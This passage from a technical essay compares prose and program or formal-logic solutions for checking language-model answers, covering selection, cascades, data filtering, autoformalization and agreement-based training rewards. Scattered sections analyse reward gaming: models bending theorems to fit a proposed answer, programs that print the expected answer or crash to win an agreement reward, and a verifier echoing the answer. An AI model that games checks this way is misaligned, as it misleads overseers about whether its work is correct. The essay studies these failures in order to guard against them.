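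Whether this helps depends on how often the formats differ in accuracy on the same question and how well the model chooses. Call the format that is more accurate overall method 1 and the other method 2. For a question x, let R(x) be method 2's chance of being right minus method 1's, and let ρ(x) be the probability of selecting whichever method is more likely to be right. The error rate after selection is

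err = err₁ − E[ |R(x)| · (ρ(x) − 1{R(x) < 0}) ],

where err₁ is the error rate of method 1, E is the average over questions, and the last term is 1 on questions where method 1 is the better choice and 0 elsewhere. A question adds nothing if both methods are equally good at it. Where method 2 is better, every correct selection reduces the error. Where method 1 is better, a correct selection only preserves what method 1 would have achieved anyway, and a wrong one increases the error.

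On GSM8K, OpenAI's Codex solved 10.0 percent of the questions correctly only in prose and 17.1 percent only with a program. Always choosing the program's answer would be correct on 63 percent of these questions. Codex chose correctly on 74.8 percent of them, which raised its overall accuracy from 71.5 percent with programs alone to 74.7 percent. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 80.8 to 82.6 percent and GPT-4's from 94.6 to 95.6 percent.

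Zhao and colleagues prove that a selector can help even if it usually picks the worse method, provided that its good picks fall on questions where the methods differ a lot. This is not very reassuring, because nothing guarantees that its mistakes will fall on questions where the choice matters little.

The choice also depended on the order of the two solutions. Codex picked the prose solution 71.9 percent of the time when it came first and 17.3 percent when it came second. With the prose first, selection was 69.9 percent accurate, worse than always using the program. GPT-4 was less sensitive to order, and its score differed by half a point. The main results use the better order for each of the three models, so accuracy would probably be lower for someone who chose an order without testing both. An easy precaution would be to ask twice, swapping the solutions the second time, and distrust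 any choice that changes.

ChatGPT chose correctly between two prose solutions 52.2 percent of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 60.4 percent when it chose between a prose solution and a program. An ideal chooser would have gained nearly as much from two prose solutions, so the program seems to help mostly by making the difference easier to judge. If one solution lists Maria's four salaries and the other has a loop from 1 to 5, the discrepancy is visible in the text. It is harder to choose between two similar paragraphs that end in different sums.

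Selection can also be combined with voting. ChatGPT reached 88.2 percent accuracy on the GSM8K test when it generated and selected solutions five times per question and the most frequent result was taken as the answer. A vote among 80 prose solutions reached the same accuracy but cost about six times as much, $180 against $29 for the whole test at 2023 prices.

### Calling a stronger model

A cascade answers easy questions with a cheap model and sends hard ones to an expensive model. Yue and colleagues built one in 2024 that samples both prose solutions and programs from the cheap model and uses their consistency to decide whether to accept its answer. Saparkhan and colleagues point out that the system draws a fixed set of about 20 samples per decision, which uses up some of the saving. Their own results suggest two samples would often be enough.

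In the earlier example of 1,000 invented problems, the cheap model's two formats agree on 828 answers, 778 of them right, and the cascade sends the other 172 problems to the stronger model. If a call to the stronger model costs 20 times as much as one cheap solution, the cascade costs 2,000 + 172 × 20 = 5,440 units, compared with 20,000 for using the stronger model on every problem. But even if the stronger model solves all 172, the final accuracy is only 95 percent, because it never receives the 50 problems on which the two formats agreed on a wrong answer. If the stronger model reads those problems correctly and would have scored 97 percent by itself, the cascade loses at least two points of accuracy in exchange for a 73 percent saving.

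The other danger is that the stronger model may be no more accurate than the weaker one on the questions it receives. In Ding's simulation of a cascade on GPQA, which used agreement among samples in one format, the best setting was right 36 percent of the time. Always using GPT-4.1 mini would have given 40 percent at a lower cost than escalating, and always using the full GPT-4.1 would have given 33 percent. The cascade was sending its uncertain cases to a model that was more consistent but less accurate. Cascade builders should therefore test the expensive model on the questions that produce disagreement, since its average benchmark score can mislead.

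The expensive model can also judge the two cheap solutions instead of solving the problem. Zhao and colleagues tested this with prose solutions from ChatGPT and programs from Codex. ChatGPT chose correctly between them 70.6 percent of the time, for a final accuracy of 81.2 percent, and GPT-4 chose correctly 84.8 percent of the time, for a final accuracy of 84.4 percent. But a judge can only choose between the two answers, and both were wrong on 12.2 percent of the questions. GPT-4 by itself solved 94.6 percent of the same test in prose, so it would probably have helped more by solving the disputed questions from scratch.

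### Keeping agreed solutions as training data

Agreement can also decide which model-written solutions go into a training set, though most filters that researchers have described don't compare prose with code. *AceMath* (2024) kept solutions whose final answers matched those of another model, which left 800,000 training examples. *FLAMES* (2025) used one model to sample three solutions to each synthetic problem. The strictest version of its filter kept only the problems on which all three answers matched.

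The most similar method is a filter that compares solutions in two programming languages. In *Synthetic Function Demonstrations Improve Generation in Low-Resource Programming Languages* (2025), a model wrote problems with solutions as Excel formulas, then solved the same problems again in Python. The researchers ran both and kept the problems on which the results matched, about half of them. They needed rules for deciding when two values were equal, partly because Python counts positions from 0 and Excel from 1. Nobody had labeled the problems by hand, so the match rate doesn't show how many of the kept solutions were wrong or how many of the discarded ones were right. Removing only the formulas that failed to run also produced useful training data.

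Saparkhan and colleagues also filtered the translated programs on which they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, keeping 2,790 programs from the 4,000 problems after several rounds. Because the prose solutions were already correct, checking the programs against the answer key in effect tested whether program and prose agreed, but it gives no error rate for problems without a key.

The GSM8K accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report can be used to roughly estimate the effect of keeping only problems where the prose and program answers agree. With ChatGPT, this filter would keep 70.6 to 81.2 percent of the problems, depending on how many of the wrong answers matched, and up to 13 percent of the kept answers would be wrong. With GPT-4, it would keep 91.5 to 94.4 percent, with at most 3 percent of the kept answers wrong.

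The filter would also throw away every problem that only one format solved, 18.8 percent of the total for ChatGPT and 5.6 percent for GPT-4. These problems are probably among the more valuable, because the model can solve them but not reliably. *FLAMES* similarly warns that filters in general may remove legitimate problems, especially harder ones, along with the bad ones.

The errors that remain are also worse for training than the same number of random errors. A model learns very little from a stray addition slip, because the next slip will be different. But if the filter keeps Maria's $126,000, it will tend to keep the same misreading in every similar problem, each time with a prose solution and a working program to support it. Sending the disagreements to a person or a stronger model would recover some of the hard problems, but misreadings shared by both solutions would stay in the training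 set unless somebody also checked a sample of the matching answers.

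## Logic solvers and proof assistants as the second format

When the second format is a logic solver or a proof assistant, the software guarantees the deduction as well as the arithmetic. The main remaining risk is that the formalization may not mean the same thing as the question.

### Two encodings of Maria's salary

A faithful encoding for Z3 relates each year's salary to the previous one:

```
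s1 == 30000
s2 == s1 + 2000
s3 == s2 + 2000
s4 == s3 + 2000
total == s1 + s2 + s3 + s4
```

Z3 returns `sat` with a total of 132000. Adding `total != 132000` produces `unsat`, which proves that the constraints allow no other total.

A model that assumes there is only one raise writes `s3 == s2` and `s4 == s3` instead. Z3 again returns `sat`, now with a total of 126000, and adding `total != 126000` again produces `unsat`, which proves that these constraints allow no other total. The solver has made no mistake, since $126,000 is the right total for a single raise. If the prose solution contains the same misreading, the two formats agree on the wrong answer.

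*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies encodings that run and return the expected `sat` or `unsat` but differ in meaning from a trusted reference encoding. To compare encodings A and B, the paper uses one Z3 query to look for values that satisfy A but not B, and another to look for values that satisfy B but not A. The encodings are equivalent only if both queries return `unsat`. Maria's two encodings fail this test because a third-year salary of $34,000 satisfies one and violates the other. Both queries are needed because an encoding that only omits a constraint still accepts everything the full one accepts, so one of the queries finds no difference.

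Of 950 encodings that models wrote for 197 problems, 260 returned the expected verdict without being equivalent to the reference. Comparing verdicts can't detect any of these, which is a particular problem for true-or-false questions, where the verdict is the whole answer.

### Whose mistakes the solver removes

In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), a model translates the premises and a conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols for "all", "some", "and" and "not". A theorem prover called Prover9 then labels the conclusion true, false or uncertain. The researchers compared this method with GPT-4's prose reasoning on 182 problems from FOLIO, a set of logic questions written by experts. Each method's answer came from a vote among ten samples.

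The prose solutions were right on 75.3 percent of the problems and LINC on 72.5 percent. At least one of them failed on 74 problems, and both failed on 21. At those accuracies, independent errors would have produced about 12 joint failures. But Olausson and colleagues examined the 21 and found that 16 were ambiguous or incorrectly specified. Without those 16, five joint failures remain, compared with about six expected from independent errors. Removing faulty problems only from the joint failures makes the pair look somewhat better than it should, but the result still suggests that the two methods rarely fail together on a well-posed logic question.

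GPT-4's prose solutions often failed at deduction. In one problem, international students with an F1 visa must apply for a work permit, and Mike, an international student, must also apply for a work permit. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, although students with other visas might need a permit too. Prover9 doesn't make that mistake. LINC's failures came from translating problems into logic. In one case, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry has read *Walden*. GPT-4 left out of its translation that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge.

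A control experiment, in which GPT-4 wrote the formulas as before but drew the conclusion itself, shows that formal notation alone does not make the errors differ. The group measured how often two methods gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the problems that at least one of them got wrong. For pairs of the three methods in which GPT-4 did its own reasoning, this share was 0.52 to 0.56. For LINC paired with any of those three, it was 0.14 to 0.22. LINC and prose reasoning therefore gave the same wrong answer on roughly 10 to 16 problems and were both right on 108, so about 87 to 91 percent of the answers they agreed on were right.

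SatLM, the other 2023 system, gives no answer when the solver reports a problem with the constraints. How much this helps depends on the kind of question. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, Ye and colleagues found that 71.8 percent of Codex's encodings led to the right answer, 21.2 percent led to a wrong one, and 7.0 percent produced an error, a contradiction or an ambiguity. The solver therefore flagged only a quarter of the failures. On CLUTRR, which consists of puzzles about family relationships, it flagged three quarters, probably because the facts in a family puzzle constrain one another, so one wrong fact often causes a contradiction. A wrong equation in a word problem usually still has exactly one solution, so the solver reports no problem.

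### Proving sampled answers

In *Don't Trust*, Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024) used a proof assistant to filter answers before voting. Google's Minerva 62B wrote 64 prose solutions to each problem. A model then combined the question with each solution's final answer to make a theorem. For example, if a herd of camels and dromedaries has 180 heads and 304 humps, and a solution gives 56 as the number of dromedaries, the theorem is that c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304 imply d = 56.

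Minerva also turned the prose steps into an outline of a proof, and Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean, tried to fill in the gaps automatically. The system tried to formalize each solution ten times and kept it if any attempt led to a proof. It then chose the most common answer among the solutions it kept. If it kept none, it used an ordinary vote over all the solutions.

On GSM8K, the filter raised accuracy from 67.2 percent with ordinary voting to 71.4 percent. When GPT-3.5 wrote the theorems instead of Minerva, accuracy reached 79.4 percent. The gain was largest for the small Minerva 8B, whose accuracy rose from 27.7 to 48.4 percent when the larger Minerva 62B wrote the theorems. As with PROVE, much of that gain probably comes from the stronger model's interpretation of the question. If the theorem states the problem correctly, only the right answer is provable, and the weak model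 needs to produce it only once in 64 tries.

The prose reasoning contributed little. When Zhou and colleagues removed the proof outline and let the automated provers work on the theorem directly, accuracy on three sets of competition problems fell by only 0.7 to 2.7 points. The method therefore mostly checks answers, and its reliability depends on the theorem.

### Bending the theorem to fit the answer

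The model that writes the theorem sees the proposed answer, because the prompt ends with an instruction to show that the result is, say, 56. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes changed a formula to make the claim true, a risk that a separate program doesn't have. Asked to show that Maria earned $126,000, a model might write a single raise to make the theorem provable, even if it would have read the question correctly without seeing the answer.

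A model allowed ten attempts is more likely to change the theorem at least once to fit a wrong answer. If the chance is 5 percent on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance that this happens in at least one of the ten is about 40 percent.

Zhou and colleagues added two filters. One replaces the theorem's conclusion with "false" and discards the theorem if Isabelle can still prove it, because such a proof means the premises contradict each other. The other asks the model whether the theorem is a faithful translation. Removing either filter lowered accuracy by up to 2.6 points. Only the second filter could catch the single raise, and only if the model detects the change.

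A simpler precaution is to have the model formalize the question before it sees any proposed answer, then insert each candidate answer into the same theorem. The model could still misread the question, but it could not adapt the theorem to the answer.

A formalization can be wrong even when the translator read the problem correctly and had no motive to misstate it. Isabelle's natural numbers have no negatives, so 1 − 2 is 0. A theorem that uses them to formalize 1 − 2 + 3 therefore gives 3 instead of 2.

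### Checking each step of the prose

In *VERICOT* (2025), Feng, Weir and colleagues check the reasoning in a prose solution step by step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into logic, and Z3 tests whether it follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model looks for a missing premise in the source text or in common sense. For instance, the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" follows from his birth in 2005 only after the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year.

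The table gives results on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), tax law questions (SARA) and biomedical questions (BioASQ). The last column follows from the other three.

| Questions | Solutions that passed | Right, among all | Right, among those that passed | Right, among those that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 75.8% | 94.1% | 61% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 80.0% | 87.0% | 79% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 81.4% | 84.3% | 80% |

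Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is correct on the logic puzzles and modest evidence elsewhere. Failing it is very little evidence of a wrong answer on the tax and biomedical questions, where about four in five of the solutions that failed the check still had the right answer.

VeriCoT translates the prose, so it can repeat the same misreadings. If the prose says Maria earns $32,000 in both her second and third years, the model can add the premise that she gets only one raise, and every step then follows. A second model can compare the added premises with the source, which is the only step that goes back to the question. Without the added premises, no more than 3.3 percent of solutions passed on any of the three sets.

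Feng and colleagues also showed the model its errors and let it revise. On ProofWriter, the pass rate rose from 45.2 to 60.1 percent, but overall accuracy fell from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. On the other two datasets, the pass rate rose by 8 to 10 points and accuracy by about one point. This gap is a reason to be careful about using such a check as a target, though it doesn't prove that the model was distorting the logic to pass.

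*Safe* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematics with Lean. To check a step that rewrites an inequality, it takes the old inequality as the premise and the new one as the claim to prove. The prompt allows the model to mark a step as needing no check or as beyond what Lean can handle.

### Testing whether a formalization is faithful

Software can compare two formulas exactly, but it has no equally exact way to compare a formula with an English sentence. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) considers syntax checks robust but calls checking the meaning an open challenge. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that natural language is often ambiguous, so some sentences have no single correct formalization. Researchers have therefore developed indirect tests, which differ mainly in whether they include a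 second reading of the original question.

A round-trip test translates a formalization back into English, formalizes that English, and uses a solver to compare the two formal versions. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) reports that rules that failed this test drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in meaning as rules that passed, as measured by a separate language-inference check. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), 135 of 144 software requirements passed the first time, and the other nine passed after one repair.

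But the round trip never uses the original text after the first formalization. The single-raise constraints become "Maria's salary rises by $2,000 after the first year and then stays the same," which becomes the same constraints again. The test finds unstable translations, so it misses a misreading that stays consistent.

Singh and colleagues evaluated several tests by the probability that each scores an equivalent encoding above a non-equivalent one, where 0.5 is chance. A back-translation test reached only 0.578.

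It helps to compare the English back-translation with the original question, as *FMC* (2025) does for competition problems formalized in Lean. A back-translation that says "then stays the same" plainly conflicts with a question that says "a $2,000 raise each year." The comparison also involves reading the question again, though the model doing it could still make the same mistake, particularly if it also wrote the formalization.

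A model can also judge the formal text directly. Singh and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter judge on encodings that Z3 had compared with reference encodings, including some with deliberate errors such as a reversed inequality. On the 950 encodings, the judge scored 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote among five samples. Some of the test questions appeared in the training data, but the judge still scored 0.955 without them. The judge reads each question afresh, but it learned what counts as faithful from the reference encodings, so it may have learned any misreadings they contained.

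*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) found that numerical checks and tests for contradictory premises caught mistakes that every model judge had missed. These checks work only on complete proofs or on theorems that software can evaluate numerically.

### Several formalizations of the same text

Another test is to have several models formalize the text separately and then compare the results with a solver. *Autoformalize Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li et al., 2024) uses theorem provers to group equivalent candidates, and chooses among them using both the grouping and a back-translation score.

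Amazon uses redundant formalization in Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), a commercial service that tests a chatbot's statements against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The results below come from a later version by An, Bayless and colleagues.

ARc first turns the policy into a set of logical rules. Three models then independently translate the chatbot's statement into a premise and a conclusion, and a solver checks whether each translation implies the same claim. By default, all three must agree. Comparing translations is stricter than comparing verdicts, because two different formulas can both be judged "valid" for different reasons.

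The solver's deduction can catch errors that language models miss. In one example, a chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that this wasn't enough to visit a park in the low season. Two Claude models, one of them with extended reasoning, accepted that answer. The solver found that the visitor could bring the total cost, including tax, down to $35.34 by spending $9 on discounted credits.

The group tested ARc on 563 statements about policy documents, three times each. Requiring three matching translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10 and correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of a possible 1,131. This may be a reasonable trade for a company that could be liable for a false promise, but the same requirement would discard nearly half of the good examples to remove 17 bad ones if it were used to filter training data.

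Each translation involves a new reading of the statement, but different models can misread it in the same way, as Ding's results suggested. More importantly, all three translations use the same formalized policy, so an error in that policy affects them all.

In a case study of an airline's refund policy, people spent several hours correcting the rules. Wrong approvals fell from two to none on 18 statements that ARc should have rejected, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44. The editors had used most of these test cases while making the corrections, so the improvement on new questions may be smaller. Some of the problems were in the policy itself, which offered a refund for a five-hour delay without making clear whether a passenger who still took the flight could claim one.

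*FOL-Proof* (2026) uses a grammar of English, rather than a language model, to derive the possible meanings of a sentence, then tests whether the logical formula a model wrote for that sentence is equivalent to at least one of them. This avoids repeating the model's misreading, but it cannot determine which meaning of an ambiguous sentence the writer intended.

The table applies these tests to the single-raise encoding.

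| Test | What reads the question again | Does it catch the single raise? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the solver | Nothing | No |
| Checking for contradictory premises | Nothing | No |
| Round trip, comparing formulas | Nothing | No, if the translations are accurate |
| Back-translation, comparing texts | The comparing model | If that model reads the raise correctly |
| Several formalizations | Each formalizing model | If at least one reads the raise correctly |
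| Grammar-based readings | The grammar | If the grammar covers the sentence and doesn't allow the single-raise reading |

### A failed proof is not a disproof

When two numerical answers differ, at least one is wrong, but an answer such as "Maria earned $132,000" may still be right if Lean doesn't find a proof of it. The formalization may be wrong, the model may have written a poor proof, or an automated prover may have run out of time. Some subjects are also hard to formalize. Zhou and colleagues left out geometry and probability because Isabelle had limited support for them.

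Evidence against the answer requires a proof of its negation, so a careful system tries to prove both.

| Claim proved? | Negation proved? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answer follows from the formalization |
| No | Yes | The answer conflicts with the formalization |
| No | No | No verdict |
| Yes | Yes | The premises contradict each other |

Only the second row is a disagreement between the formats. In the third, the check gives no verdict, and treating that as disagreement discards many correct answers. In the ARc test, 67 percent of all statements were valid, as were 64 percent of those ARc did not approve, so a lack of approval was almost no help in telling whether a statement was right. *Instantiation-Based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks Using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) also reports near-perfect precision for its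 solver-based check, but only on part of the questions. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training with Lean, likewise treats a failed check as inconclusive.

On FOLIO, "uncertain" can be the correct label, but Prover9 also returns it when the model's translation omits a needed fact, such as that Harry is a person. LINC answered "uncertain" on 57 percent of the problems, compared with 41 percent for natural-language reasoning. Its "true" and "false" answers were right 93 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent. A "false" from the prover is therefore a serious reason to doubt a natural-language answer of "true," but an "uncertain" may only mean that the translation left out a fact.

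Keeping these results apart also helps with repairs. ARc has separate labels for a conclusion that conflicts with the policy, one that the policy leaves open, and a statement that the three models translated differently. An and colleagues had a model revise rejected answers for up to five rounds, using ARc's explanation each time. ARc eventually approved 83 percent of the answers that had conflicted with the policy and 69 percent of those the policy had left open, but only 25 percent of those with differing translations. For that last group, correcting the formalized policy worked better, for example by adding a missing variable or merging two that overlapped.

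## Agreement as a training reward

Filtering answers by agreement doesn't change the model. In the example of 1,000 invented problems, the prose solutions and programs agree on 828 answers, 778 of them right, and discarding the other 172 problems changes neither number. Rewarding agreement during training does change the model, which writes both solutions. Each match makes the solutions behind it more likely, so the match rate goes up. This can happen because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it has started to make the same mistakes in both formats.

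At best, training would remove every slip and raise accuracy from about 85 percent in either format to 94 percent. But the number of agreed wrong answers would rise from 50 to 60, because slips would no longer make the two answers differ on some of the misread problems. The match rate would be 100 percent, but the model would still be wrong on 6 percent of the problems. The match rate can also reach 100 percent if training goes badly.

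### The simplest agreement reward

Suppose the model writes one prose solution and one program from the question alone, and the reward is 1 if their answers match and 0 otherwise. For a given question, let P(a) be the probability that the prose gives answer a, and Q(a) the probability that the program does. The expected reward is

J = Σₐ P(a)·Q(a).

J does not depend on which answer is correct. It reaches its maximum of 1 whenever both formats always give the same answer, so a question with one correct answer and 999 wrong ones has a thousand optima.

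A constant answer is one such optimum. A model that answers 0 to every question in both formats earns the full reward, much like Blum and Mitchell's pair of classifiers that label every page positive. Training only strengthens answers that the model already produces sometimes, so a sudden jump to 0 is unlikely. An easier way to earn the reward is to write a program that crashes and a prose solution that ends without an answer. The two match if the scoring code records a failed run as an empty answer, so a crash should always count as a mismatch.

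A program can also earn the reward by printing the prose answer. If the model can see the prose solution when it writes the program, `print(126000)` matches every time, while a loop that calculates the answer sometimes starts a year late. The reward therefore favors printing the answer over calculating it. Hiding the prose solution makes this harder, but the model can still solve the problem in comments and print the result, as Qwen3-Coder did with the problem about Sharon's bus.

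The third case is a misreading that both formats learn, and a small calculation shows how it spreads. Suppose the only two answers to Maria's question are $132,000 and $126,000. Let a be the share of prose solutions that are right, and b the share of programs. Then

J = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

The slope of J is 2b − 1 with respect to a, and 2a − 1 with respect to b. Training therefore improves each format only while the other is right more than half the time. If the prose starts at 40 percent and the programs at 55 percent, the prose improves a little at first, but the programs get worse about twice as fast. Once the programs drop below 50 percent, the prose gets worse too, and both formats end at the wrong answer, $126,000. If the programs start at 70 percent instead, both end at the right answer, $132,000. When the two formats learn at the same rate, the outcome depends on whether their starting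 accuracies average more than 50 percent.

That is also the condition for winning a large majority vote among equal numbers of prose solutions and programs. Adding a second format to the reward helps if the programs are right more often, but the reward still favors the answer that would win the vote. Wang and colleagues designed their own training method to address only bad luck in sampling, not the bias in the vote. *Co-rewarding* (2025) varies the wording instead of the format, rewarding agreement between answers to a question and to a paraphrase of it.

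Training on a majority answer also makes that majority harder to reverse. The main studies use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which takes a group of solutions to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training makes each solution more or less likely. In their JURY-RL paper, Chen and colleagues show that when the reward is agreement with the majority, and the majority has a share v of the group, the advantage is √((1 − v)/v) for its members and −√(v/(1 − v)) for everyone else. With seven solutions against one, each of the seven gets +0.38 and the dissenter, which may be the only correct solution, gets −2.65. Once all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the question has no further effect on training, whether the answer is right or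 wrong.

With true labels, a simple fix is to reward consistency only when the final answer is correct. *Thyme* (2025) does this by multiplying its bonus for an answer that follows from the model's reasoning by the reward for a correct answer. Without labels, that correctness reward isn't available. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, running many candidate programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. Training makes the programs that agree least with the others less likely and gives no positive weight to those that agree most. A misreading shared by many programs therefore gets no direct reward, but it still becomes more likely as the alternatives become less likely.

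### T³RL: extra votes for answers that code confirms

T³RL, from Liao and colleagues, keeps the majority vote of TTRL but lets code influence it. For each unlabeled question, it works as follows:

1. The model in training writes 64 prose solutions.
2. A separate verifier model reads the question and one solution at a time, and writes a short Python program for each.
3. Python runs the program. If the output equals the solution's final answer, the solution counts as verified.
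4. Each unverified solution gets one vote and each verified one gets ω votes, where ω is a fixed weight such as 5.
5. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label. Every solution that gives this answer earns a reward of 1, verified or not, and the others earn 0.

The verifier's program can be anything from a translation of the solution to a fresh derivation, so the method is somewhat further from pure translation than its description suggests. The prompt tells the verifier not to assume that the solution is correct, to prefer recomputing the answer from the problem, and to use the solution as a hint for how to solve it.

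When many solutions misread the question, the result can depend on whether the verifier works mostly from the question or simply translates each solution into code. Suppose 36 of 64 solutions give Maria the wrong answer of $126,000, 20 give the right answer of $132,000, and the other 8 give various other answers. A verifier that works mostly from the question might confirm 15 of the 20 right solutions and only 3 of the 36 wrong ones. With ω = 5, the right answer then wins by 80 votes to 48. A verifier that simply translates confirms all of them, and the wrong answer wins by 180 to 100. At this weight, a right answer with less than a fifth as many solutions as the leader cannot win even if the code confirms every one of them.

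T³RL did better than TTRL in all 15 comparisons, across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, and this consistency is better evidence than the size of any one gain. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8 percent with T³RL and 15.8 percent with TTRL. AIME has only 30 questions, so a gain of five points is one and a half more correct answers, averaged over 16 evaluations. On the easier MATH-500, the gains were 1.1 to 2.2 points, mostly within the variation between runs.

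The verifier in the main experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, solves only 1.7 percent of AIME problems, so it has little knowledge of its own to pass on to the trained model. Liao and colleagues also used models from the trained model's starting family, with each serving as its own verifier.

| Model in training | TTRL | T³RL, own verifier | T³RL, separate verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
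| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8% | 16.7% | 20.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 13.3% | 16.9% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4% | 39.8% | 40.0% |

Self-verification keeps nearly all of the AIME gain for two of the models but only 0.9 of 5.0 points for the 1.5B model, perhaps because a model specialized in mathematics writes poor Python. The headline result therefore depends on having a different model, even a weak one, write the code.

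Running code accounts for only part of the gain. The 1.5B model reached 18.3 percent when the separate verifier judged solutions just by reading them, and execution added another 2.5 points. With a larger 7B verifier, judgment alone gave 20.0 percent and execution raised it to 21.7.

The verifier is also weak. Its verdicts were right 73 to 75 percent of the time for the three models in the table, but only 25 to 39 percent of the solutions it approved were correct. Rejecting every solution would have been more accurate. The actual verifier still helps because it approved 41 to 59 percent of the correct solutions and, by calculation, only about a fifth of the wrong ones. Giving approved solutions a few extra votes is therefore enough to improve the pseudo-labels. Counting only approved solutions was less reliable, probably because the verifier rejects about half of the correct ones. The exact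 weight hardly mattered, since ω = 2 came within 0.4 points of ω = 5.

The check lowers accuracy when the models are too weak. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier and an equally small model in training, average accuracy was 14.3 percent, against 15.7 percent for TTRL. In one of the printed failures, the verifier reasons in Python comments and ends with `print(1)`, which repeats the answer from the solution it was supposed to check. The verifier wrote this degenerate program, of the kind described above, because it could not follow the instructions; it had not been trained with a reward for doing so. If training had also rewarded the verifier for matching the solution's answer, this script would have received the full reward.

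Liao and colleagues also gave the tools to the model being trained, which wrote and ran code within its own solutions, and took the majority vote over the results. Performance got worse. They attribute this to reasoning errors mixing with malformed code and failed runs, creating noise that the vote amplifies. The simple agreement reward may have a similar problem, because it needs a model to write usable programs while it is still learning.

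One experiment replaced Python with Z3 and used puzzles about two characters, each either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. In the printed example, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. The verifier writes `A = not B` and `B = A xor B`, and Z3 finds that A is a knave and B a knight. The untrained model got 52.1 percent of these puzzles right. TTRL lowered this to 48.6 percent and T³RL raised it to 78.5 percent. The much larger gain may be related to the encoding. In the example, the constraints encode only the puzzle, not the proposed solution, so Z3 solves the puzzle independently. The sentences are also short and follow a fixed pattern, which makes them hard to misread.

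The same check could also filter answers without any training. Liao and colleagues tested this by taking 16 solutions from the untrained 1.5B model and applying the weighted vote to them at answer time. This scored 20.8 percent on AIME, the same as the trained model with a single solution, and 51.5 percent on AMC, another competition set, where the trained model scored 50.9 percent. On these two sets, training did not add accuracy but saved computation, because the filter used 59 times as many tokens per question. On MATH-500 the trained model was clearly better, with 74.6 percent against the filter's 65.5.

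All of these models trained on the questions they were tested on, though without the answers. Some of the improvement carried over to other questions. After training on AIME alone, the 1.5B model scored 68.0 percent on MATH-500 with T³RL and 65.5 percent with TTRL.

### JURY-RL: a vote proposes, a proof decides

JURY-RL takes the most frequent of eight answers to a question, without using code to adjust the vote, and rewards it only if a Lean proof confirms it. Three outside models, each with 32 billion parameters, produce the proof. A formalizer writes up to eight Lean statements of the question with the proposed answer, a checker selects one that it judges faithful to the English, and a prover makes up to 16 attempts at a proof. If an attempt succeeds, the solutions with that answer receive a reward of 1 and the others receive 0.

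A failed proof search settles nothing, so Chen and colleagues needed a fallback. Giving everybody zero would waste the question, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group. Their fallback, ResZero, moves reward from the unproved majority to the other answers. If α is the majority's share of the group, the rewards are

- −cα + cα² for a solution in the majority, and
- α(z − ū) + cα² for any other solution,

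where z is the share of the remaining minority solutions that give the same answer, ū is the average of z, and c is 0.01. The rewards always add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight solutions give Maria $126,000, three give $132,000, and one gives $122,000. If no proof of $126,000 is found, the four $126,000 solutions get −0.0025 each, the three correct $132,000 solutions get about +0.086 each, and the $122,000 solution, which contains an addition error, gets −0.25. This moves the model towards the right answer, as the fallback is meant to do.

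But this fallback can also push the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose five solutions correctly give $132,000, three give $126,000, and the prover fails. All the minority solutions now agree, so z equals ū and only the small terms with c remain. GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels c, leaving advantages of −0.77 for the right answer and +1.29 for the wrong one. These are the same values training would use if $126,000 were the labeled answer. The worst case for this fallback is a minority that consistently misreads the problem, because solutions that share a misreading tend to agree with each other more than solutions with slips do.

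How often this matters depends on the quality of the Lean pipeline. On the training problems, 84.5 percent of the answers it confirmed were right (its precision), and it confirmed 88.0 percent of the right answers (its recall). A 72-billion-parameter model acting as judge had a precision of 75.9 percent and a recall of 96.1 percent. Lean's kernel does not accept false proofs, so the wrong confirmations come from formal statements that differ from the question. The formalizer works from both the question and the proposed answer. Minerva worked from the same two inputs and sometimes altered a theorem to fit the answer.

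For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of majority answers with a proof rose from 53.0 to 70.7 percent during training, and the share that were right rose from 50.9 to 67.9 percent. If precision and recall stayed constant, training was rewarding a wrong answer on about 11 percent of questions by the end, and the fallback was penalizing a right answer on another 8 percent. Plain voting with the same majorities would have rewarded a wrong answer on 32 percent. Because the two shares rose together, the model does not seem to have learned to exploit the faulty formalizations, at least in this run.

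The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and the rest in coding, instruction following and general knowledge. All training used 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset.

| Model in training | Majority vote | Answers from a 72B model | JURY-RL | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.64 | 35.13 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
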